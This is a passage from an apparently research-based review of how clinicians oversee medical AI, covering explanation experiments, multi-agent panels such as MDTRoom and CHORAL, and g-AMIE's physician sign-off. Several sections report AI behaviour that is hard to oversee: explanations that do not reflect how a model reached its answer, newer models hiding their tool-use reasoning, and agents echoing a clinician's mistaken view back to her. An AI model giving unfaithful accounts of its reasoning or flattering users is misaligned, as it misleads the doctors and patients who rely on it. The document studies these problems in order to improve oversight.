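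Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues found better results for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

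Part of that advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step format. But the advantage disappeared when the analysis included only cases where GPT-4's output was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats.

| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | How often radiologists followed a wrong one |
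|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. The comparison with the list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the step-by-step explanation as with almost no explanation. Each format had only four to seven wrong diagnoses, not all in the same cases, so small differences between formats are weak evidence.

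The poor result for the list indicates that more alternatives do not always encourage more thought. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so a radiologist may stop looking for a sixth.

Average effects can also hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images alone, 65 with an AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 with the estimate, and 14.3 with both. The difference between the last two could easily be chance.

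Some participants did worse with explanations than without them. One agreed with the AI on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve, but neither experience nor attitudes to AI predicted who would improve. Confidence rose slightly at each stage, but stated trust in the AI did not rise and may have fallen. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants trusted the AI less because its explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves.

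With ten participants, the study could detect only large average effects. The AI alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. An explanation that made them rely less on the AI could therefore have made their estimates worse.

Chanda and colleagues found that physicians usually resisted CORA's wrong answers when they saw no support in its citations, but usually accepted them when they did see support. Citations may therefore not be safer than a written rationale, even though a doctor can open the source. The 219 decisions in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both, also show how much weight physicians gave to that support.

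| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 144 | 75 |
| CORA was right | 84% | 67% |
| Physician gave way | 75% | 25% |

Physicians were three times as likely to defer to CORA when a citation seemed to support its answer, although those answers were only somewhat more reliable. They did not defer to 33 of the 50 correct answers that had no apparent support. The citations probably did not cause the whole difference in how often physicians deferred, because a physician who already finds an answer plausible may also read its sources more generously.

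Where three physicians rated the same question, the majority judged that only 60.6% of the individual sources CORA cited supported its answer. A link to a real publication gives a source for a claim, but someone still has to read the publication to see whether it supports the claim.

### Why a readable trace may not be faithful

Even a trace that persuades experts may not report what produced the answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the classifier made the prediction and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so it could only describe features of the picture that fitted the prediction. When the classifier mistook an atypical but benign mole for melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. That description might be accurate, but it doesn't explain why the classifier was wrong.

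When a language model explains its own answer, the explanation is also generated text. Spitzer and colleagues caution that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision and then give little help in verifying it. In their experiment, GPT-4 sometimes gave the right diagnosis with an incorrect explanation. A doctor therefore can't judge the diagnosis by the explanation alone, though an incorrect explanation isn't proof of an unfaithful one, since a model can reason badly and still reach the right answer by luck. The radiologists in the experiment followed correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%).

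Tool logs are stronger evidence of what a model did than its written explanation. If the log shows that o3 searched for adenosine and asthma, the search took place, and anyone can read what it returned. But the log doesn't show whether the result changed the answer. The asthma case came from a pool of examination questions and image quizzes, so o3 might have seen a similar question in training and favoured verapamil before it searched.

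One way to test this is to run the case many times with and without the search, and with and without the asthma. If the model recommended verapamil just as often without the asthma, asthma could not be the main reason. In Yan and colleagues' example, the model without tools chose adenosine, which suggests that the search mattered, but a single example can't rule out chance.

Yan and colleagues also point out that users can't see why a model calls one tool rather than another. They chose o3 partly because newer models hide more of this process. Doctors who use a newer model may therefore get more accurate advice but see less of the reasoning they would need to check it.

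In a multi-agent system, a log of the agents' messages can show when an agent changed its vote, but the agent's stated reason for the change is also generated text. The last step in ArgMed-Agents is faithful in a strict sense, because anyone who applies the solver's rules to the same graph will get the same result. But language models write the arguments in the graph, and the graph does not show why they raised one objection and missed another.

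Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) screened 1,042 records for *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* and found only nine studies of agentic systems with explicit explanations, one of them on ArgMed-Agents. All nine systems gave explanations in text, and most also linked to sources such as guidelines or publications. The explanations mostly showed the steps of the workflow, not how the underlying models turned inputs into outputs. Few of the studies described in any detail how a person would oversee the system.

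An explanation can also be more faithful without being more useful. Nicolson and colleagues' model estimated age by comparing parts of a scan with parts of its training images, and it showed those comparisons as its explanation. This is much closer to a faithful explanation than GPT-4V's account of another model's prediction. Yet it did not clearly improve the sonographers' estimates, while the GPT-4V explanations helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right.

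### Whether doctors need an explanation to be responsible

The uneven benefit of explanations raises the question of whether medical AI needs them at all. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on this question and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They identify the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Alex John London as the leading figures on either side. Floridi would add explicability to the traditional principles of medical ethics, such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm. London argues that accuracy matters more, and that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

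Supporters of London's position point to paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants. Doctors prescribe these drugs because trials and experience show that they help, although their mechanisms are partly or wholly unclear. On this view, a hospital should ask how well an AI system performed in rigorous tests, and an explanation of its inner workings is helpful but not essential.

Blackman and Veerapen quote one reply about lithium, a mood stabiliser. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she knows what she considered when she decided to prescribe it. If her patient differs greatly in age or ethnicity from the people in the trials, she can decide against it. With an opaque AI, she doesn't know which factors led to the recommendation. This is a good argument for telling doctors which patients the developers tested the system on, but a weaker one for explaining each recommendation,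 because she can compare her patient with the test population without an explanation.

Critics also reply that drug trials transfer more reliably to new settings than AI tests do. They cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. Explaining each result would not have fixed the lighting, and local testing finds such problems more directly.

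The case for explanations seems strongest when a system has tested well but is wrong about a particular patient. If the system was 90% accurate in testing, the doctor still doesn't know which recommendations belong to the other 10%. If the explanation lists the facts behind the recommendation, she may notice that one is false or that something she knows is missing. The explanation should be short and refer to things she can look up. Describing the model's internal calculations would not help her much.

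Accountability needs a different kind of record. After a patient is harmed, investigators may want to know which model versions ran, what the tools returned, what the agents wrote to one another and which agents changed their votes. A hospital can keep all of this even if no doctor reads it on a ward round. The hospital also needs a record of the doctor's own reasons. If she has checked the patient's asthma and the guideline, she can cite them to defend giving verapamil, even without knowing how o3 works internally. That defence isn't available if her only reason is that the trace was convincing.

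Blackman and Veerapen accept the case against opaque systems that act on their own, but object that many writers equate using an opaque tool with letting it decide. They compare medical AI with clinical practice guidelines and dispute that a clinician breaches her duty of care by using a tool she cannot explain. Doctors do follow guidelines without re-examining every trial behind them. However, a guideline has named authors and cites its evidence, and thousands of doctors read the same text, so someone is likely to notice a mistake. A panel of AI agents writes its recommendation for one patient, and that patient's doctor may be the only person who reads it.

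London's argument also depends on systems being well tested, and panels of agents haven't been yet. None of the nine systems in Collaco and colleagues' review had been used prospectively in patient care. A doctor who accepts that performance matters more than explanation would still have little reason to rely on a panel's date for restarting apixaban. Until such panels are tested on patients like hers, she has to be able to justify the date herself.

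## Interfaces that show clinicians where agents disagree

A doctor who has to justify a panel's recommendation needs to know which parts are in doubt. Disagreement among the agents is one clue, but it is usually hidden in a long log, and the final recommendation may leave it out, as our patient's report left out nephrology's objection to day seven. Two systems from 2026, MDTRoom and CHORAL, display these disagreements. Clinicians who tried them said they found conflicts and alternative interpretations more easily. Neither study tested whether this led to better decisions.

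### Why long transcripts are hard to use

For *Within the MDT Room*, Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026) first interviewed eight clinicians, one of them a vet, who had tried an existing system in which several agents debate a rare disease diagnosis and the discussion appears as running text. The clinicians had five to seven years' experience and saw rare diseases about once a month.

All eight had trouble following what each agent had concluded, how its conclusion had changed and which evidence supported it. The agents mixed citations, inferences and diagnoses in the same paragraphs, and each looked at a slightly different part of the patient's data. Seven of the eight said that disagreement was useful to know about but hard to find. A cardiologist pointed out that in a real meeting, dissent is obvious because it interrupts the conversation. In the log, opposing views sat in neighbouring paragraphs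 with nothing to show that they conflicted.

Clinicians also wanted to step in when an agent went wrong, but the agents wrote faster than the clinicians could read. One said that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already made several suggestions based on the error. Another wanted to give a laboratory result to only one agent.

### A session in MDTRoom

Kuai and colleagues built MDTRoom to address these complaints. It is meant for diagnosing rare diseases, but our patient with the bleeding ulcer can illustrate how it works.

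The doctor enters the case in ordinary prose. Qwen3-Max, a language model from 2025, sorts the text into items such as symptoms, laboratory results and imaging. The doctor can correct, add or delete items before the discussion starts. If the model has omitted the ibuprofen, she can add it at this stage, provided she has read the nurse's note. She then chooses which specialist agents take part.

During the discussion, one panel of the screen always shows the patient's data. Coloured badges on each item show which agents relied on it and for which conclusion, and the doctor can see the guidelines or publications those agents cited. The creatinine result might have a nephrology badge for "wait", while the ibuprofen might have no badge at all. A missing badge is easy to overlook, but a doctor who notices it can tell that no agent used the fact. Otherwise, she would have to read the whole transcript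 to find out.

An item gets a conflict badge when at least two agents rely on it and reach different conclusions. This rule can miss a disagreement caused by one agent ignoring an item. Our cardiology agent chose day seven because of the stroke risk and never mentioned creatinine, so the creatinine result would have no conflict badge, even though it is the reason the nephrology agent disagreed.

A second panel shows the discussion by round. A timeline shows how the agents' support is divided among the competing conclusions, and each agent has a card with its current opinion. A strip between rounds lists the agents that changed their opinions. Our doctor would see at once that the nephrology agent had changed from "wait" to "day seven", and she could open its card to read the stated reason.

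The last panel lists conflicts as active or resolved. For each one, the clinician can highlight the disputed data, compare how the agents used the evidence, or ask them to reassess it. MDTRoom also records when each conflict began, which agents changed their opinions and when it ended.

The "resolved" label could mislead the doctor. Our nephrology agent changed its position without a new creatinine result, and MDTRoom would presumably list that conflict as resolved once the agents agreed. Kuai and colleagues list resolved and open disagreements separately so that clinicians can concentrate on the open ones, and she might therefore never look at this one. It would be safer to keep a conflict open until an agent cites new evidence or the doctor closes it herself.

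To correct the agents, the doctor selects data, writes an instruction and chooses which agents receive it. For example, she could send the ibuprofen entry and the latest creatinine result to the nephrology and pharmacology agents and ask them to reconsider the dose. Their answers appear as an extra round, and the earlier rounds stay in place so she can compare the opinions before and after her correction.

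### How clinicians rated MDTRoom

Kuai and colleagues then asked 12 other people with clinical backgrounds to work through two cases, one with MDTRoom and one with a plain transcript. The same model and agents produced the discussion in both conditions. Because people get better with practice, the researchers varied which interface and which case came first.

Participants rated each interface from 1 to 7. The p-value in this table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the interfaces were equally good.

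| Rating | MDTRoom | Transcript | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking how agents' opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 | below 0.001 |
| Seeing how agents used evidence | 5.83 | 3.92 | 0.003 |
| Identifying conflicts and their causes | 5.58 | 3.25 | 0.004 |
| Correcting one agent without restarting | 5.83 | 3.67 | 0.004 |
| Understanding the overall reasoning | 5.33 | 4.75 | 0.250 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 | 0.531 |
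| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 | 0.015 |

All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom. They also rated it less frustrating, but their ratings of effort, time pressure and their own performance did not differ significantly.

Some of these results were almost guaranteed, because the transcript used for comparison had no list of conflicts, no view of each round and no way to address a single agent. The high ratings for those tasks therefore mostly confirm that the new features work. A well-organised summary of the same discussion would have been a more demanding comparison.

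The more informative result is that overall understanding and confidence did not clearly improve. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in understanding. The lack of a gain in confidence may even be welcome, because a doctor who has just seen where the agents disagree should not necessarily feel surer of the answer.

The participants were also young, with an average age of 26.8. Ten were 27 or younger, and four were between 20 and 22. A 21-year-old listed with three years' experience probably counted years of study. The results may not apply to senior doctors, who have more knowledge to challenge the agents but may have less patience for doing so.

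All the numbers Kuai and colleagues report are participants' own ratings of how the task felt. Participants had to reach a working diagnosis, but the researchers do not report how many diagnoses were right. Participants may have misjudged a conflict even when they believed they understood it.

In interviews, nine participants said they began with the highlighted data when using the display, judged it themselves and then read the agents' interpretations. With the transcript, they had read the agents first and then tried to trace the claims back. If doctors really work this way, the display could help them form a view of the data before an agent's argument influences them.

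Seven participants came to the discussion with a diagnosis in mind and opened the cards of agents that agreed or disagreed with it. This saves time, but a doctor in a hurry could open only the cards that agree with her. Six said the marked conflicts drew their attention to unusual findings they might not have recognised as important, and one mentioned a bone marrow biopsy and an antibody test.

However, clinicians who focus on the conflicts have less attention for the points on which agents agree. In the audit of medical agents, a whole panel accepted a wrong answer after one agent mistook a specimen's label for a clamp. A list of conflicts at the end of that discussion would have been empty. Such displays can't reveal a mistake that every agent shares, and a doctor may take an empty list as a sign that nothing is wrong.

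Adding graphics did not always help. The panel of patient data and the correction tool each scored 6.25 for usability, but a flow diagram of changing opinions averaged 4.50, with individual scores from 1 to 7. Some participants found it cluttered when the agents were considering many diagnoses.

### Separate opinions in CHORAL

If agents read one another's opinions too early, they can stop disagreeing before an interface shows clinicians that they differed. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects the agents' opinions separately before they see one another's. The system uses phone-sensor data and short questionnaires to forecast how a patient's mental health may change before the next appointment.

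The researchers interviewed 12 psychiatrists about how they interpret such changes. One reported considering several kinds of symptom before thinking of depression when a patient becomes less active. A student who stops going out might be depressed, anxious, stressed or sleeping badly, or might just have exams. If one agent wrote "depression" and the others read it before making their own assessments, they might interpret the rest of the data to fit.

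CHORAL gives the same summary of the patient's recent behaviour to four agents, which assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. Each agent writes its forecast before it can see the others, so they cannot copy each other at that stage. However, all the agents run on GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and may share its errors.

An orchestrator then combines the forecasts. Each agent checks the claims about its own area and marks them as confirmed, partly supported or ruled out. The orchestrator revises its assessment for up to three rounds. It is instructed to preserve meaningful differences and not to change one forecast merely because the others are high or low. The clinician can open the original opinions and the objections. However, the screen labels both "partly supported" and "ruled out" as disagreement, so an apparent dispute may be only a suggestion to soften the wording.

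The agents also identify information they lack. The system searches the patient's past data for answers that can be found there, such as whether a similar change has happened before. When only the patient could explain the change, the system gives the clinician a question to ask. For our patient, the question might be what she takes for her knee, if an agent identified that gap.

### Whether separate opinions improved the forecasts

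Koh and colleagues tested CHORAL on data from 74 American college students, each followed for 16 weeks. The system made 2,960 forecasts of whether depression, anxiety, stress and sleep problems would be high or low about two weeks later. The students were not psychiatric patients, and the sleep outcome came from sensors instead of their own reports.

Most states were low, so a system could score well by always predicting "low". Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of high states and the share of low states that the system predicts correctly, so always predicting "low" scores 0.5. The false alarms below are calculated from the published rates. Evidence coverage is the share of available data types, such as sleep or location, that the final assessment cited at least once.

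| Method | Balanced accuracy | Deteriorations predicted, out of 295 | False alarms, out of 2,047 | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.672 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| One agent | 0.639 | 104 | about 362 | 70.1% |
| CHORAL without extra searches | 0.640 | 129 | about 391 | 87.4% |
| CHORAL without the orchestrator | 0.657 | 137 | about 424 | 93.8% |
| Full CHORAL | 0.673 | 118 | about 295 | 89.2% |

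CHORAL was more accurate than a single agent by 0.034 (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.058), but no more accurate than assuming that every student would stay the same. It predicted 40% of deteriorations, which that assumption can never predict, but about seven in ten of its warnings were false.

CHORAL's gain over a single agent may not come from having separate agents. When the researchers removed the extra searches of past data but kept the four agents and the orchestrator, balanced accuracy fell to 0.640, almost exactly the single agent's score. Full CHORAL also processed about five times as much text per case, 392,000 tokens compared with 77,000. A single agent with the same searches might have done as well, but the researchers did not test one.

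The orchestrator made the forecasts more accurate overall. It led to about 129 fewer false alarms, but also 19 fewer correctly predicted deteriorations. This is a good reason to keep the original opinions available to clinicians, since a concern given little weight in the final assessment may be the one that matters for the patient.

The difference in evidence coverage is large, but Koh and colleagues caution that coverage measures only breadth. An assessment can mention sleep, location and phone use and misinterpret all of them. For our patient, an agent that cited the creatinine result would get full credit for it even if it drew the wrong conclusion about her dose.

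### How psychiatry clinicians rated CHORAL

Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians, 14 of them still in training, each reviewed four prepared student cases, two with CHORAL and two with the single agent's dashboard. This was a fairer comparison than MDTRoom's because the single agent's dashboard was also well organised and covered all four areas.

| Rating, from 1 to 7 | CHORAL | One agent | Significant after correction for several tests |
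|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 5.41 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Finding grounds to challenge the forecast | 5.07 | 4.45 | Yes |
| Using the evidence to appraise the forecast | 5.20 | 4.75 | Yes |
| Telling what to rely on from what to verify | 5.11 | 4.61 | Yes |
| Deciding which concerns to prioritise | 5.02 | 4.95 | No |
| Suitable amount and organisation of information | 4.50 | 4.70 | No |
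| Low risk of inappropriate judgement | 5.43 | 5.32 | No |

The clinicians felt better able to question the forecast, but they did not think CHORAL was less likely to lead them to an inappropriate or unsafe judgement. These answers are compatible because a doctor can see more reasons to doubt a forecast and still not know whether to reject it.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings don't show whether clinicians relied on the system when it was right. They could have tested this by asking each clinician for a forecast and counting how often she followed CHORAL when it was wrong, because the four cases came from a dataset in which the students' later states were known.

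In the interviews, one clinician described going back to the patient's data after seeing an agent disagree, then deciding which interpretation had better support, as the designers had hoped. Another said that he probably wouldn't read every exchange, but that he was a little more comfortable knowing the answer had been "checked from several angles". Those angles all came from one model, and Koh and colleagues warn against treating a model's agreement with itself as independent confirmation. Although the record of exchanges was meant to encourage checking, it could give people like the second clinician a reason not to check.

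Many participants thought the details would be more useful before an appointment than during it. They mainly wanted to see where the agents disagreed, what had changed and what remained unresolved. This seems sensible, but it means the system selects what to show.

Koh and colleagues note that the higher ratings can't be attributed to the number of agents alone. CHORAL also had extra searches and screens. A single model that listed three interpretations of the same data, with the evidence for each, might have earned similar ratings.

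### When the clinician corrects the agents

MDTRoom's correction tool lets the doctor influence the panel, which helps only if her correction is right or the agents can resist a wrong one. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) simulated both situations in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. All their agents ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer models have surpassed.

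In each simulated consultation, a doctor agent questioned a patient agent for up to ten turns, could order tests, and then discussed the case with a specialist agent for up to five turns. After every turn, the doctor agent gave its best diagnosis so far. The researchers measured how similar in meaning each diagnosis was to the previous one and called the least similar tenth of all turns "fault points". A turn where the diagnosis changes from pneumonia to a heart attack, for example, is probably a fault point.

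At a fault point, another agent inserted a suggestion such as "consider dermatology, cutaneous cysts". The suggestion was right or wrong, with or without reasons, depending on the test. Liu and colleagues call these suggestions human interventions, but they were written by an agent that had access to the correct diagnosis. Its right suggestions were therefore more reliable than a real doctor's would be.

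The table shows the share of correct final diagnoses in three of their tests.

| Suggestion | 50 cases | 25 cases, suggestion during the patient interview | 1,061 cases, suggestion at a fixed moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 25.4% |
| Right | 56% | 60% | 28.8% |
| Right, with reasons | 60% | 64% | 30.2% |
| Wrong | 48% | 32% | 26.9% |
| Wrong, with reasons | 48% | 32% | 29.7% |

In the 50 cases, right suggestions added three to five correct diagnoses and wrong ones removed one. Liu and colleagues conclude that the system was as sensitive to misleading suggestions as to helpful ones, but these numbers are too small to establish that. In the 25-case test, where every case had fault points with both the patient and the specialist, wrong suggestions did much more damage, reducing correct diagnoses from 15 to 8.

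In the largest test, by contrast, wrong suggestions did no harm, and wrong suggestions that came with reasons did almost as well as right ones. The suggestions in this test named only a specialty and always came between the patient interview and the specialist discussion. Perhaps any prompt to think again was slightly useful, or a broad specialty was too vague to mislead. The tests differed in several ways at once, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

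The paper's headline improvement of "up to 40%" deserves particular caution. It seems to rely on a test of 25 cases with a baseline accuracy of 19.0%, which is impossible because accuracy on 25 cases must be a multiple of 4%. A score of 4 out of 21 would give 19.0%, and the same baseline appears in another test, of 21 cases.

Liu and colleagues also tried suggestions that imitated nine common biases in human reasoning. Accuracy fell from 50% to 44%, or by three cases in 50, with an overconfident suggestion and was between 46% and 52% with the others. Any of these differences could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions also led to more test requests and more disagreement between the doctor and specialist agents, while right ones sometimes led the doctor agent to stop early and bypass the specialist. A sudden increase in disagreement after a correction might therefore be a sign that the correction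 was wrong.

The doctor agent ignored three suggestions to consider diabetes in a patient with a rectal mass and bleeding. But when a baby had a swollen abdomen and fed poorly, a suggestion of an abdominal tumour led the agent to ask about lumps and bruising, and it missed Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder present from birth. A real doctor would believe her own mistaken correction, so it is more likely to be plausible, like the tumour suggestion, than implausible, like the diabetes one.

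If a clinician gives an agent a mistaken interpretation, the agent may repeat it back to her. A participant in Kuai and colleagues' study gave an agent her own interpretation of a disputed finding. She said that this strengthened the agent's reasoning and made her more confident in the diagnosis. If her interpretation was wrong, she had become more confident because the agent repeated her own opinion.

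MDTRoom provides a partial safeguard by letting doctors choose which agents receive a correction. If our doctor tells the nephrology agent that the creatinine rise is only dehydration, she could withhold this from the pharmacology agent and see whether it reaches the same conclusion from the data. This would be a weak check if both agents run on the same model, and it would be useless if the pharmacology agent reads the nephrology agent's new answer first.

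### Junior and senior clinicians

The same display may also work differently for doctors with different experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics who used a system called AICare. In AICare, a single model rather than a panel of agents estimates a patient's risk from repeated visits, and a language model turns the main findings into a written recommendation.

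AICare plots how a patient's risk has changed over time and lists the measurements that most influenced it. A nephrologist can click on a measurement, such as a blood protein, to see its trend in that patient, and can also compare the patient with others. Each clinician worked both with AICare and in a baseline condition.

Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the system's reasoning, which the researchers call "adversarial verification". They took slightly longer over the task, although total time did not differ significantly between AICare and the baseline. Junior clinicians interacted with AICare less and used its layout to organise their own analysis.

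This could help junior doctors learn, because the display shows them which trends to consider. It is also a little worrying, because less experienced readers were the most likely to follow wrong advice in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and here the junior clinicians made less use of the tools for checking advice. They may not have thought less carefully, though, since a doctor can study a graph without clicking on it.

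Clinicians reported less mental workload with AICare (p = 0.023) and more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.018), while their accuracy stayed about the same. The extra confidence may be misplaced, unless the clinicians had been too unsure of themselves before. This is a reason not to treat confidence ratings as evidence that an interface improves judgement.

AICare's users valued some disagreements with the system. When its reasoning conflicted with their intuition but the evidence looked plausible, they often reconsidered. Clinicians also asked for suggestions they could act on, such as a follow-up test. For our patient, a suggestion to repeat the creatinine test the next day might be more useful than another diagram of the disagreement over day seven.

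### What a trial with wrong advice would add

To find out whether a conflict display protects patients, researchers would have to give clinicians some wrong recommendations and see how they respond. One group could receive only the panel's final recommendation, a second the full transcript, and a third the conflict display. All three would see output from the same discussions, so any difference between the groups would come from the presentation.

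A trial of a display that lists conflicts between agents should include some wrong recommendations that the agents disagreed on and some that they all agreed on. If the display works as intended, clinicians will reject more of the errors that the agents disagreed on. But they may accept more of the unanimous errors, because an empty list of conflicts reassures them. A trial without unanimous errors would miss this harm.

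Unanimous errors could easily outnumber disputed ones. In the audit, reviewers in the ColaCare system had accepted at least 87% of its wrong answers in the first round. Suppose a panel makes 100 wrong recommendations in the same proportions, 87 unanimous and 13 disputed, and clinicians accept 60% of each kind when they see no display of disagreement. If the display halves their acceptance of disputed errors, they accept about four fewer. If it also raises their acceptance of unanimous errors from 60% to 65%, they accept about four more, which cancels the benefit.

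These acceptance rates are invented, and a display like CHORAL's, which includes the agents' opinions from before they saw a merged answer, might reveal more disagreement. Still, the example shows why ratings of how easily clinicians find conflicts aren't enough to determine whether clinicians make fewer mistakes.

The trial would also need to include correct recommendations, because agents disagree about these too, and a doctor who sees the disagreement might reject good advice. Researchers should therefore count how often doctors accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, along with the time spent on each case. An interface that prevents one mistake in a hundred but adds ten minutes per patient may not be worth using on a busy ward.

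To test the correction tool, researchers could take cases in which the clinician is wrong at first and the panel is right, and count how often she changes her mind and how often her correction changes the panel's answer. Liu and colleagues' simulation can't be used to measure this, because its suggestions came from a program that never had to revise them.

Such a trial need not be huge. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong recommendations from 60% to 45%, researchers would need about 175 decisions on such recommendations in each group. If each clinician saw six wrong recommendations, each group would need about 30 clinicians, or somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to be similar. For comparison, Koh and colleagues recruited 22 clinicians for their ratings.

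## Physician sign-off on the work of Google's g-AMIE agents

MDTRoom and CHORAL let a clinician question the agents while she is still deciding. Google's g-AMIE, a system of three agents, instead finishes its work before a physician approves, edits or rejects it. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this design in simulated consultations. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's draft message to the patient in 93.3% of cases, but when their edits affected the quality of the diagnosis, the edits usually made it worse.

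### From interview to draft message

AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is Google's language-model system for interviewing patients and proposing diagnoses. g-AMIE, where the "g" stands for guardrails, may take a patient's history but must not give individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A physician decides on the advice later and does not have to be present during the interview, so Vedadi and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight.

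All three agents run on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is several generations old. They divide the work and do not debate the case or vote on it.

The dialogue agent interviews the patient by text chat. It begins with a general history and keeps a running summary that guides its next question. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it shows the patient its summary, asks whether anything is wrong or missing, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

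The guardrail agent checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it, and makes up to three attempts to rewrite any reply that contains it. This second check is useful because a worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give one.

Advice is hard to define precisely. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations with only 80% agreement. The guardrail agent's model matched the final labels about 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most, so the test probably made the task look easier than it is.

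After the interview, the third agent writes a standard SOAP note (subjective, objective, assessment and plan). It summarises what the patient reported and any measurements she gave, then uses that summary and the transcript to write the assessment and plan. Finally, it drafts a plain-language message to the patient.

### The review screen

Vedadi and colleagues based the screen, which they call the clinician cockpit, on hour-long interviews with 10 outpatient physicians who had between 6 and more than 30 years of experience. The physicians described how they take over a patient from a colleague, then spent 20 minutes sketching their ideal screen. All of them wanted a SOAP note and access to the full conversation, and they wanted to be able to edit the note. The researchers had asked them to think of the AI as a resident checking in by text, which may have steered them towards a familiar format.

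The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit any part of the note and the message. She then either sends the message or tells the patient that a follow-up consultation is needed.

### The simulated trial

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often under a physician's supervision). The human groups were made up of 20 physicians with a median of 4.5 years of experience, 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages.

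Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years of experience, reviewed the drafts without knowing who had done each interview. Then 19 independent physicians, who had the scenarios' correct answers, evaluated the results. The last row of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
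| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

An automated rater, running on the same model as the agents, compared the leading diagnoses with the known answers. This comparison is less open to bias in the agents' favour than a judgement of quality would be. The rater also found that g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and that the human groups' plans included slightly fewer.

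g-AMIE did better than both groups on most measures, but Vedadi and colleagues caution that the set-up probably understates what clinicians can do. The clinicians had to work by text, without training for the task, and under a rule designed for an AI. The rule may have been especially awkward for physicians, who learn to connect history-taking with diagnosis and are used to telling patients what they think.

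g-AMIE did better than the clinicians in the trial, but the task was designed for g-AMIE. No group of physicians saw patients in the usual way, so the results can't show that an AI interview followed by sign-off is better than an ordinary appointment.

### What the edits changed

Across all three groups, reviewers judged that about 40% of sections needed a clinically significant change. For g-AMIE, they most often changed the plan, which they judged to need such a change in half the cases. They added tests or more urgent care and shortened g-AMIE's long notes, sometimes by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. Busy reviewers may therefore cut explanations that designers add to help them check the work.

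Judging by the percentages, edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four cases, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. g-AMIE's diagnoses were also already good, which left less room for improvement, and Vedadi and colleagues mention regression to the mean as a possible explanation. Edits to the plans generally made the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better.

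g-AMIE sometimes recorded things that did not match the conversation, about as often as the clinicians did. In one case, it missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected such errors, which they could detect by comparing the note with the transcript.

The trial was not designed to measure over-reliance. The researchers planted no errors, and the reviewers did not know which drafts came from an AI, although the length of g-AMIE's notes may have revealed this. In a real clinic they would know, and that might raise or lower their trust in the drafts.

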